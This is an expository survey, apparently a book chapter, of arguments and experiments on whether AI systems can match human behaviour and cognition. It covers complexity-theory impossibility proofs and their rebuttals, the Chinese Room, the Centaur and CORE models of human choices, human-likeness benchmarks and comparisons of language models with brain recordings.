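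Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it with work that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. If the work doubles each time *n* goes up by one, even small problems soon take too long to solve. The table shows how long a machine that performs a billion steps a second takes in each case.

| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
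| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

The proof uses a second problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Its name is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that each consist of a string of *n* bits and a label, 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to work out which. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a quick method for learning human behaviour would also solve this problem quickly:

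1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing scores 50%.
2. Run the learning method on the examples many times. If it succeeds only once in a hundred runs, 500 runs will include at least one success more than 99% of the time.
3. Test every program it produces on new examples. Ten thousand are enough to reveal a margin of a few percentage points.
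4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, a perfect program must exist, since otherwise nothing could beat the coin. If none does, there is no perfect program, because the method would almost certainly have found something better than guessing.

Hirahara's result rules out a quick solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no quick learning method exists either. They call this the Ingenia Theorem.

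The result depends on an assumption from complexity theory. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a quick method for it would yield quick methods for a huge family of problems whose solutions are easy to check, including many scheduling and logic problems. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist, even if programs can make random choices, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a quick way to make the pieces and fit them together would also be a quick way to make the whole. They still think computation is a good way to theorise about the mind, but they reject the belief that because thinking could in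 principle be a computation, engineers will inevitably reproduce it.

If the argument works, machine learning can't even match human behaviour across the full range of human situations, so it hardly matters whether the steps match. It would also give the popular argument the support it lacks, because the program behind human behaviour would exist, but examples of that behaviour would not be enough to find it in any reasonable time.

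### Is human behaviour a worst case?

The first step in the list is the weak point. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce a method that learns from human behaviour, but then run it on strings and labels that can follow almost any pattern. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn very well from human behaviour and be useless on such data. Running it on Perfect-vs-Chance would then not solve that problem, so there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy notes that in the original paper's appendix, the method has to learn whatever the distribution of examples. No quick method can do that, but this is a long-established result, which Guerzhoy traces to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984.

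Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" and conclude that no machine can learn to label them, though neural networks have done so since 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones, which is trivially easy.

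It is a mistake to assume that a particular problem is as hard as the hardest of its kind. Satisfiability, for example, is the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds. The general problem is NP-hard, but a simple method solves it quickly if each condition mentions only two variables. To show that human behaviour is too hard to learn, one would need to show that it has the kind of pattern that learning algorithms fail on. Guerzhoy thinks it is highly structured instead. For instance, chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have a hierarchy of parts.

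Van Rooij and colleagues consider only patterns that some fast process could generate, a condition that human behaviour presumably meets. Guerzhoy replies that the condition excludes too little. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards. Its output comes from a fast process but is unlearnable, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is unlearnable in the same way.

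A defender of the proof could look for such patterns in human behaviour, since people can follow procedures. Someone with a pencil and a rulebook could encrypt a message, for example. Guerzhoy objects that working memory is small, so people usually do long procedures on paper, and those procedures may become learnable if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out the steps, the task may become unnatural. Neither a machine nor another person could predict a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key.

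Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Ingenia's favourable conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming perfect data, but they may have made it much harder by requiring the method to handle patterns that never occur in human life.

This objection defeats the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show that machines can learn human behaviour. As with the 20 yes-or-no facts, the question is still whether the learner's assumptions suit the pattern. The structure of language may help. *Language Writ Large* (2024) offers hunches about regularities that emerge only in very large amounts of text and may explain why ChatGPT does so much better than expected. Children learn human behaviour, so some learner has suitable assumptions for it, though theirs come from a long evolutionary history.

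Guerzhoy (2026) has since added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. It concerns someone who believes that physical processes produced human beings but that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. Guerzhoy argues that this person must accept either that the standard assumption about hard problems is false or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption.

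The example of evolution is a weaker objection to the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, but a stronger one to the broader conclusion that nobody can engineer a mind by any feasible search. Even there, results about how difficulty grows with *n* don't show how hard one case is, and evolution only had to produce human beings, not solve the problem at every size.

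### A changing world and an endless test

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for a different barrier to matching human behaviour. They hold that people, and the processes that make them intelligent, are complex systems that no model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer. They also say that people act in a non-ergodic world, meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past may be a poor guide to the future. A model trained on such a record would sooner or later encounter situations the record does not cover.

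Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections. The first is theoretical and relies partly on universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired. They are right that this objection doesn't refute them, because the theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. The second objection is that models keep getting higher scores on standard tests. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the test questions have leaked into training data, that some tests are badly made and that developers optimise for the scores.

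Their main argument needs more than the unpredictability of people, because a machine can imitate something without predicting it. A weather program can generate a realistic storm without predicting next month's weather in Paris, and a machine could likewise talk as a person might without predicting what any particular person will say next. People also learn from a limited past and still cope with new situations, so a changing world doesn't by itself rule out a machine that does the same.

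Fokas's point about testing every human goal also concerns behaviour, but it is an argument about evidence. Fokas is responding to a popular definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which he thinks suits machines but misses the essence of human thought. He is right that exhaustive testing is impossible, because the count of word strings shows that nobody could check a machine's replies to even a tiny fraction of possible sentences. But examiners don't test people exhaustively either. A driving examiner watches a learner on a few streets and infers how they would drive on others. A machine can be tested by sampling too, since one that failed one task in a hundred would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 tasks drawn at random.

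Human goals are hard to sample at random because nobody has a complete list of them, and a sample might miss rare but important ones. This limits how confident anyone can be that a machine matches people in everything, but it doesn't prevent someone from building such a machine.

Testing can answer Fokas's other objections only in part, or not at all. According to SciTechDaily, Fokas holds that AI can't connect widely separated subjects through metaphor and imagination to reach results that were never an explicit goal. A single good example would count against this claim, because it is about behaviour. Fokas also claims that AI lacks subjective experience, but a list of completed goals wouldn't show whether it has any.

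### Gödel's theorem

Fokas also appeals to a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, as did the philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose from 1989 onwards. The theorem concerns any system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically, that covers ordinary arithmetic and that never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a statement about whole numbers, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If the system contained a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that this proof exists, and therefore a proof of the opposite of G, which would be a contradiction. The system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

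Lucas applied this to minds. Suppose someone claims that a machine is a complete model of Lucas's mind. Lucas can construct that machine's G and see that it is true, but the machine can never prove it. Lucas therefore can't be that machine, and the same reasoning works for any other. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Penrose concluded that machines cannot emulate some facets of human thinking, and that telling truth from falsity takes consciousness as well as intelligence. Guerzhoy adds that Penrose allows thinking to be some kind of computation, but only one that no ordinary computer could carry out.

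The usual reply is that Lucas has claimed too much. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, Lucas would have to know that the machine is consistent, which nobody could tell by inspecting a program as complicated as a model of a whole mind. People also contradict themselves, so an accurate model of a person might well be inconsistent, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley posed a similar problem for Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but this hardly shows that their minds are superior to Lucas's.

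The arithmetic inside a language model, for example, follows fixed rules exactly, but the statements the model produces include mistakes and contradictions. Those statements don't form a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem places no limit on which true statements can be among them.

The Lucas–Penrose argument is mainly about process, since its conclusion is that mathematicians do not recognise truths by following an algorithm. If the argument is right, there should also be a difference in behaviour, with mathematicians able to establish something that no machine can, but nobody has produced an example.

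### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle could accept that a machine behaves exactly as people do and still deny that it thinks. In a thought experiment from 1980, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a large rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules specify. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think a native speaker is replying, but Searle still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer, like the person in the room, only handles symbols according to their shapes, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

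Alan Turing had taken the opposite view thirty years earlier. He proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains, Turing meant that a machine nobody could tell apart from a person would be intelligent, not just simulating intelligence. Turing had in mind a machine with a billion bits of storage, about 125 megabytes.

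Many of Searle's critics say that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese, and that the person is only one part of it, like a single cell in a brain. Searle replied that someone could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head and still understand no Chinese. The critics answer that the memorised rules might then amount to a second mind, whose knowledge of Chinese the first can't reach. Intuition is a poor guide here because a working rulebook would be far too large to memorise, and a person following it by hand might take millions of years to produce one reply.

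Other critics propose a program that copies every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker, which would match the person's process as well as their behaviour. Searle rejects this too, saying that one could build the same pattern out of water pipes and valves, and the pipes would not understand Chinese. The argument is therefore about understanding alone, and no test of what a machine does or discovery about the steps it follows counts against it.

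Some simulations produce the thing they simulate, and others don't. A program that simulates a cash register adding up a bill really does add up the bill, because addition consists in getting from the numbers to their total. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Searle thinks a computer model of thought is like the model of the storm, because thought depends on the physical powers of the brain as wetness depends on water. But he doesn't explain which powers those are, and people who think thought is more like addition can't prove their view either.

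Language model researchers are also divided. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 people in the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Some of the doubters argue, much as Searle did, that a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but connects it only to other words, because it has never felt a tickle.

Mitchell and Krakauer prefer a definition that experiments can address. They describe human understanding as having concepts, which are internal models of things and their causes that people can use to predict, draw analogies and work out what would have happened if something had been different. A language model that contained something similar would understand in that sense. If a model instead got the same results from vast numbers of correlations, they suggest, scientists might have to recognise a new, nonhuman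 kind of understanding. Researchers can investigate which of these is happening inside a model, whereas nobody has proposed an experiment that would satisfy Searle.

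## Do AI models behave the way people do?

By the end of 2026, AI models could do intellectual work that no person had managed. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof comes with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November the evaluation group METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

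Doing a task well is different from doing it as people do. A pocket calculator multiplies better than people because it doesn't make mistakes like forgetting to carry, so its behaviour doesn't match theirs. To match people's behaviour, a model has to give their wrong answers as well as their right ones, and its answers have to vary about as much as theirs.

### Human mistakes

Some language models have made the same kinds of mistakes as people. In a 2023 study in *Nature Computational Science*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave a series of models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. As the models grew larger, they gave the tempting answer more often, until ChatGPT, which mostly avoided it. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported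 in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that their models, like people, reasoned better about familiar situations than about arbitrary ones, including in versions of Wason's card puzzle.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared process than shared right answers, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. But human writing contains many examples of these mistakes, so a model trained on it might reproduce them without whatever causes them in people. A few puzzles are also weak evidence about behaviour in general, so researchers have begun using much larger collections of experiments.

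### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to match human behaviour, using the results of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover memory, learning to sort objects into categories, planning over several steps, and "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, as if between slot machines. Binz and colleagues rewrote every session as plain English text containing the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and its outcome.

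Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues froze those weights and added small sets of new ones called low-rank adapters. A step that turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192 others needs about 67 million weights, but an adapter reduces the 8,192 numbers to eight and expands them again, which takes only 131,072. The adapters increased the model's total number of weights by 0.15%. Training adjusted them to make each participant's actual choices more probable, not to improve the model's predictions of the surrounding text. Further training on a narrower set of data is called fine-tuning.

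Binz and colleagues kept back 10% of the participants for testing. For each choice, they took the probability *p* that the model had given to what the person actually did, and charged the model

cost = −ln *p*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gave the person's choice a probability of 90% pays 0.105, and one that gave it 10% pays 2.303. Someone who guesses between two options gives each 50% and pays 0.693 every time. On average Centaur paid 0.44, so if all the choices had been two-way, it would have removed about 37% of the guesser's cost. The table makes the same calculation for the models that Binz and colleagues compared it with. The middle column gives the constant probability that would produce the same average cost.

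| Model | Average cost per choice | Equivalent probability | Share of a two-way guesser's cost removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% | 0% |
| Llama, without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% | 16% |
| Standard cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% | 19% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% | 37% |

The percentages are only a guide, because many of the experiments offered more than two options, and guessing at random among four gives a loss of 1.386. No model could get the loss down to zero, either. If a person picks the left button 80% of the time, with no other pattern to their choices, even a model that knows this exactly has an average loss of 0.50.

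Centaur, the fine-tuned model, did better than the original Llama in every experiment. In all but one, it also beat the standard cognitive models, a set of 14 that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because each cognitive model used the same settings for every participant, while Centaur could pick up each person's habits from their session so far.

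Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments it had not been trained on. One was a new version of the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some uncertainty, to a second choice that may be rewarded. The version in Psych-101 used a story about spaceships, and the new one used a story about magic carpets. Centaur's prediction error (negative log-likelihood) was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model. In a bandit task with three options, Centaur's error was 0.42. The cognitive model's was 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing, because it had been fitted to a two-option task and its parameters did not transfer.

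On logic problems based on the American law school admission test, Centaur predicted people's answers with a log loss of 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama (lower is better). The real test has five options per question, and guessing randomly among five gives a log loss of 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur did better than Llama but no better than random guessing.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, so Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a bandit task that measures how people explore, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, some use what they know about where each first choice leads, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated sessions showed a similar spread. In economic games, Centaur predicted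 human choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's choices with only 35%, as one would expect of a model tuned to people. Its activations also predicted brain recordings slightly better after the tuning.

### What Centaur's critics found

A model can predict people well for the wrong reasons, just as BERT used the word "not" to pick the right statement. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time in some task. A rule that always gives the previous choice an 80% probability will have an average log loss of 0.50 per choice. This is lower, and so better, than the cognitive models' average across Psych-101, even though the rule contains nothing about the task. If the rule made its own choices, it would press the same button about five times in a row on average before switching, whatever the payoffs.

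In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argued that much of Centaur's advantage is of this kind. They found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even when given only the participant's earlier choices, without the task. In other tasks, it fell behind once the choices were removed.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another they kept only the sequence of buttons pressed. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. A model that obeyed this order would have predicted people very badly.

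Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when given no instructions or false ones, and on two of the four when given only the button presses. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also reported that each alteration made its predictions significantly worse, so it was using at least some of the information they removed.

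The false order is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, not to follow instructions itself. If a transcript opens with an order to press J and then shows the participant pressing other buttons, a sensible forecaster will expect the participant to keep ignoring the order. The record of each trial also shows most of what the task involves. In one experiment, a participant refuses to plant a tree with a given number of leaves and branches and then learns how many points planting it would have earned. A reader could work out the aim from a few such lines.

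The simulations are also in dispute. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* presents Centaur as exploring much as people do, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur struggles to reproduce the patterns that psychological tasks were designed to reveal, including the way people explore. In some runs, Centaur never switched after the better option in a task became the worse one. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people must notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed, a specialised model predicted people's behaviour better than Centaur, which had not been trained on that test.

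*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur's output on the two-step task resembles people's, but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where a first choice will lead, which theories of human learning require. It is fair to require Centaur to match the human process as well as the output if it is supposed to explain human thought. But the objection depends on those theories being right about people and on the mechanism being visible in the network's design, and a network could learn such a mechanism without anyone building it in.

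### A test of the shortcut explanation

The most systematic test of the shortcut explanation comes from outside the Centaur team. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, gave fourteen smaller language models the same kind of training. They then stripped information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

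retention = (ln *k* − cost with altered text) / (ln *k* − cost with full text)

Here *k* is the number of options, so ln *k* is the log loss from guessing uniformly at random. If a model's loss on a two-way task is 0.44 with the full text and 0.50 with altered text, it keeps 0.193/0.253, or 76%, of its advantage over guessing. A model that does only as well as guessing on the altered text scores zero, and one that does worse has a negative score.

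Removing the instructions left an average retention of 84%, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", retention fell to −12%. With only the choices left, it was −26%. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to the content of the stimuli and feedback. Predicting from past choices alone worked for the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

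Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects and order carries no information. It changed the predictions considerably in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer. A model that merely continued a pattern of button presses would be unlikely to show such a difference.

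These results are evidence against a pure shortcut, though they come from models with at most 14 billion weights, not from Centaur itself. The missing information may not be the only reason for the negative scores. The models had trained on complete transcripts and had never seen a game that pays "some points", so the strange text may also have misled them. Training new models on the stripped transcripts would show more clearly how much the choices alone can predict.

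Model size made little difference on familiar experiments, where models with about a billion weights or fewer matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did much better, but only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had not trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that models trained on human choices estimate how predictable people are in the kinds of experiment covered by the training data, and are not theories of how people choose.

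Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than three older theories but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and saw that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies, which fitted as well as Centaur and which anyone can read. For this use, Centaur has to predict choices accurately but does not have to produce them the way people do.

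### How Centaur's authors responded

Centaur's developers have answered parts of the criticism with new experiments. In 2026 they reported that Centaur still predicted people's behavior better than Llama on tasks outside its training set, drawn from Psych-201, a new collection three and a half times as large as the original. *Centaur: A model without a theory* criticizes the model for lacking a theory but calls the original collection a valuable resource.

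In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) move closer to the critics' position. They describe Centaur as a "black-box" model and offer an alternative, CORE, which has 452,608 weights and uses principles psychologists had already proposed. CORE reads the transcript as a sequence of speech sounds and passes it through six layers of memory. Each layer stores only the part of the input that its memory failed to predict, lets old associations fade, and retrieves whatever resembles the current situation.

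On 597,873 choices by new participants, CORE's loss averaged 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.55 for a transformer of similar design and 0.65 for Centaur. CORE had an advantage over Centaur because it had trained on experiments that Centaur had not, but it also beat the transformer in all 62 studies. When Binz and Schulz had CORE take part in experiments by itself, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It did well on exploration but badly on language and social judgement, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. It failed to detect ungrammatical sentences, for example. It also missed some patterns of learning, such as people learning better when they practise one rule at a time instead of mixing rules.

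CORE is closer to an explanation than Centaur because researchers can remove a component to see what it contributes. A version with a single layer reproduced only 22 effects. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's principles are easier to interpret than its computations, because training still determines how CORE selects what to store and retrieve.

### Does progress make models more human-like?

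Centaur and CORE were trained on human choices, but most models aren't. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning to 50 ordinary language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments involve judging, for example, who is to blame for an accident, what someone is trying to do, or whether a pile of objects will fall. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so Wu and colleagues measured how closely the models' average answers followed people's averages across questions. Their measure was *R*², the squared correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. To estimate how well people agree with one another, they split the participants into random halves and compared the two halves.

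| Material | Best model | People compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' average responses matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so unreliable data can't account for the whole gap between the model and people. Larger models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can automatically check a model's answers in mathematics and code during training, but not its judgements about blame.

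Wu and colleagues don't think the gap comes from models being too good. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini was about as accurate as people (73% against 79%), and it resembled people more where it was more accurate. But Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, so their result doesn't apply to puzzles such as the bat and ball, where resembling people means getting the answer wrong.

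Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used Psych-201 to compare models that had only learned to predict text with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The further training made models worse at predicting human choices, especially in language and reasoning tasks. In successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 of the typical spread in scores. These effects are small, but they go in the same direction in almost every comparison. The models' most probable answers also matched people's less often after further training, so overconfidence alone does not explain the result. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human biases that models pick up from text. Centaur, whose further training rewarded human answers, became more human-like.

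Models may also predict text too well to resemble human readers. People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a language model gives it, which is the same formula as Centaur's loss. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026) that as models have become better at predicting words, they have become worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. A model can easily predict an obscure name it has memorised, while a reader slows down. It can also draw on the exact wording of many earlier pages, which no reader can do. Oh and Linzen propose giving models more human limits on memory.

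This is compatible with CogGym's finding that larger models are more human-like. Judgements about blame draw on shared knowledge of the world, which larger models have more of, whereas reading speed depends partly on what people forget.

### People differ from one another

When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers hardly varied, while different people give different answers. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) reviews other studies in which models gave less diverse responses and more extreme moral preferences than people do. A popular remedy is to describe a particular person to the model before asking the question. Binz and colleagues tried this with details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, and it made almost no difference to how well models predicted that person's choices.

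In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models resemble individual people in research, a less repetitive activity. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. A model then wrote the reasoning for a paper on each researcher's newest topic, with or without examples from their earlier topics. Copying the researcher's usual methods would help little, because the topic had changed. Another model scored from 1 to 5 how well the result matched the researcher's way of thinking, including their starting assumptions and preferred strategies.

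Examples of the researcher's earlier work barely helped. On starting assumptions, the Llama model scored 3.03 without them and 3.02 with them, and Qwen 3 scored 3.51 either way. Examples from the same new topic raised the scores to 3.55 and 4.07. The models seem to have benefited much more from material about the subject than from evidence of how the researcher thinks. The test is seriously limited, though, because a published introduction is a polished argument that may leave out how its author reached the idea.

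### Recombining what one knows

An older argument holds that neural networks lack something basic to human thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor (not the James Fodor quoted earlier) pointed out that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "the dog bit the man" can also understand "the man bit the dog".

Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed that people who can think *the dog bit the man* can also think *the man bit the dog* because thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can rearrange. A system that stores symbols for *dog*, *bite* and *man*, and has rules for combining them, can form both thoughts. In a neural network, they argued, unrelated patterns of activity could represent the two thoughts, so a network might have one without the other. A designer could build a network with rearrangeable parts, but it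 would then only be the hardware for a symbol system, like the transistors in a cash register. Critics replied that symbol systems don't guarantee both thoughts either, because a programmer can write rules that cover one sentence and omit the other.

For a long time, experiments seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and taught them "jump" only on its own. The networks then failed on "jump twice", which a person would understand immediately.

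In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), the same two researchers, Lake and Baroni, trained a transformer that did much better. They first taught people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. People could usually work out new combinations from a few examples. Their mistakes often followed a pattern, such as assuming that each word stands for one circle. The researchers then trained the network on a long series of small languages, changing the meanings of the words each time so that only the skill of combining words carried over. The network handled new combinations about as well as people and made similar mistakes.

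This result refutes the claim that a network without built-in symbols can't learn to combine words systematically. It doesn't refute everything Fodor and Pylyshyn said, because the network had to be trained in the skill and still failed on kinds of combination that its training hadn't covered, such as much longer sequences. A defender of their view can say that people think systematically because of how the mind is built, while the network learned to do so because of how Lake and Baroni trained it. But children also get a lot of practice in combining words, and nobody knows how much of their ability depends on it.

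Language models have since learned from ordinary text and from training on problems to combine ideas, without Lake and Baroni's special exercises. GPT-4 tended to count 30 letters correctly and 29 wrongly, which was a clear failure to be systematic. But models have also written long proofs that pass a checker such as Lean, which requires applying the same definitions and rules exactly in many new combinations. The strong claim that neural networks can't do this is no longer tenable. Fodor and Pylyshyn's other possibility was that a network which succeeds has come to run a symbol system inside itself. That is a claim about process, and a correct proof would look the same whether or not it is true.

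## Do language models work like the human brain?

Since behaviour alone can't show how a model reaches its answers, researchers have also compared models with brains directly. They give a person and a language model the same text and test whether the numbers inside the model predict the person's brain activity. By 2021 the best models seemed to predict almost all the activity that any model could predict. Later work traced much of that success to simple properties of the text, such as sentence length, and researchers still disagree about what the rest means.

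### How to compare a model with a brain

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Blood flow increases where neurons have been active, but the increase takes several seconds, and a typical scanner records each voxel only once every two seconds. Other studies use electrodes that surgeons placed on the brains of people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. These electrodes record activity millisecond by millisecond, but only in the places the surgeons needed to examine.

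The comparison has five steps:

1. A person reads or listens to a text while the machine records.
2. Researchers run the same text through the model and save the activations of one layer. In GPT2-XL, the largest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, these are 1,600 numbers for each token.
3. Speech runs at three or four tokens a second, so a two-second scan covers six to eight of them. The researchers add up or average the activations for those tokens. They often include copies from the previous few scans, to allow for the slow response of the blood.
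4. For each voxel, a regression finds the weights that best predict the recorded activity from the activations.
5. The researchers use those weights to predict the activity for text they left out of step 4, and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording. They repeat this for every layer and usually report the best one.

If *a*₁ to *a*₁₆₀₀ are the activations, the regression in step 4 is

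predicted activity = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*₁₆₀₀*a*₁₆₀₀

Step 5 is essential because some datasets contain only a few hundred sentences. With 1,600 adjustable weights and 384 sentences, a regression can reproduce the recordings exactly even if the activations are unrelated to the brain. Most researchers also penalise large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise.

A brain never responds to the same sentence in the same way twice, and the scanner adds noise, so no model could reach a correlation of 1. Researchers use the consistency of the recordings to estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, and divide each model's correlation by it. In one widely used dataset the ceiling is 0.32, so a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.24 with the recordings scores 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance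 explained, so this model explains 0.75², or 56%, of the variance that a perfect model could explain. It explains less than 6% of the total variance (0.24²), and a perfect model would explain only about 10% (0.32²).

### The high scores

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL came close to the ceiling, the best score that noise in the data allows, for people reading short passages in a scanner and for patients with electrodes reading single sentences. For people listening to stories in a scanner, it reached 32% of the ceiling, or about 10% of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, but untrained networks with random weights still scored well above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues took the results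 as strong evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction, and suggested that AI developers were converging on designs that might capture key parts of how the brain handles language.

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) tested prediction more directly. Fifty people read the transcript of a 30-minute podcast, guessing each of its 5,113 words before seeing it. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2's first choice matched the most common human guess for 49% of the words.

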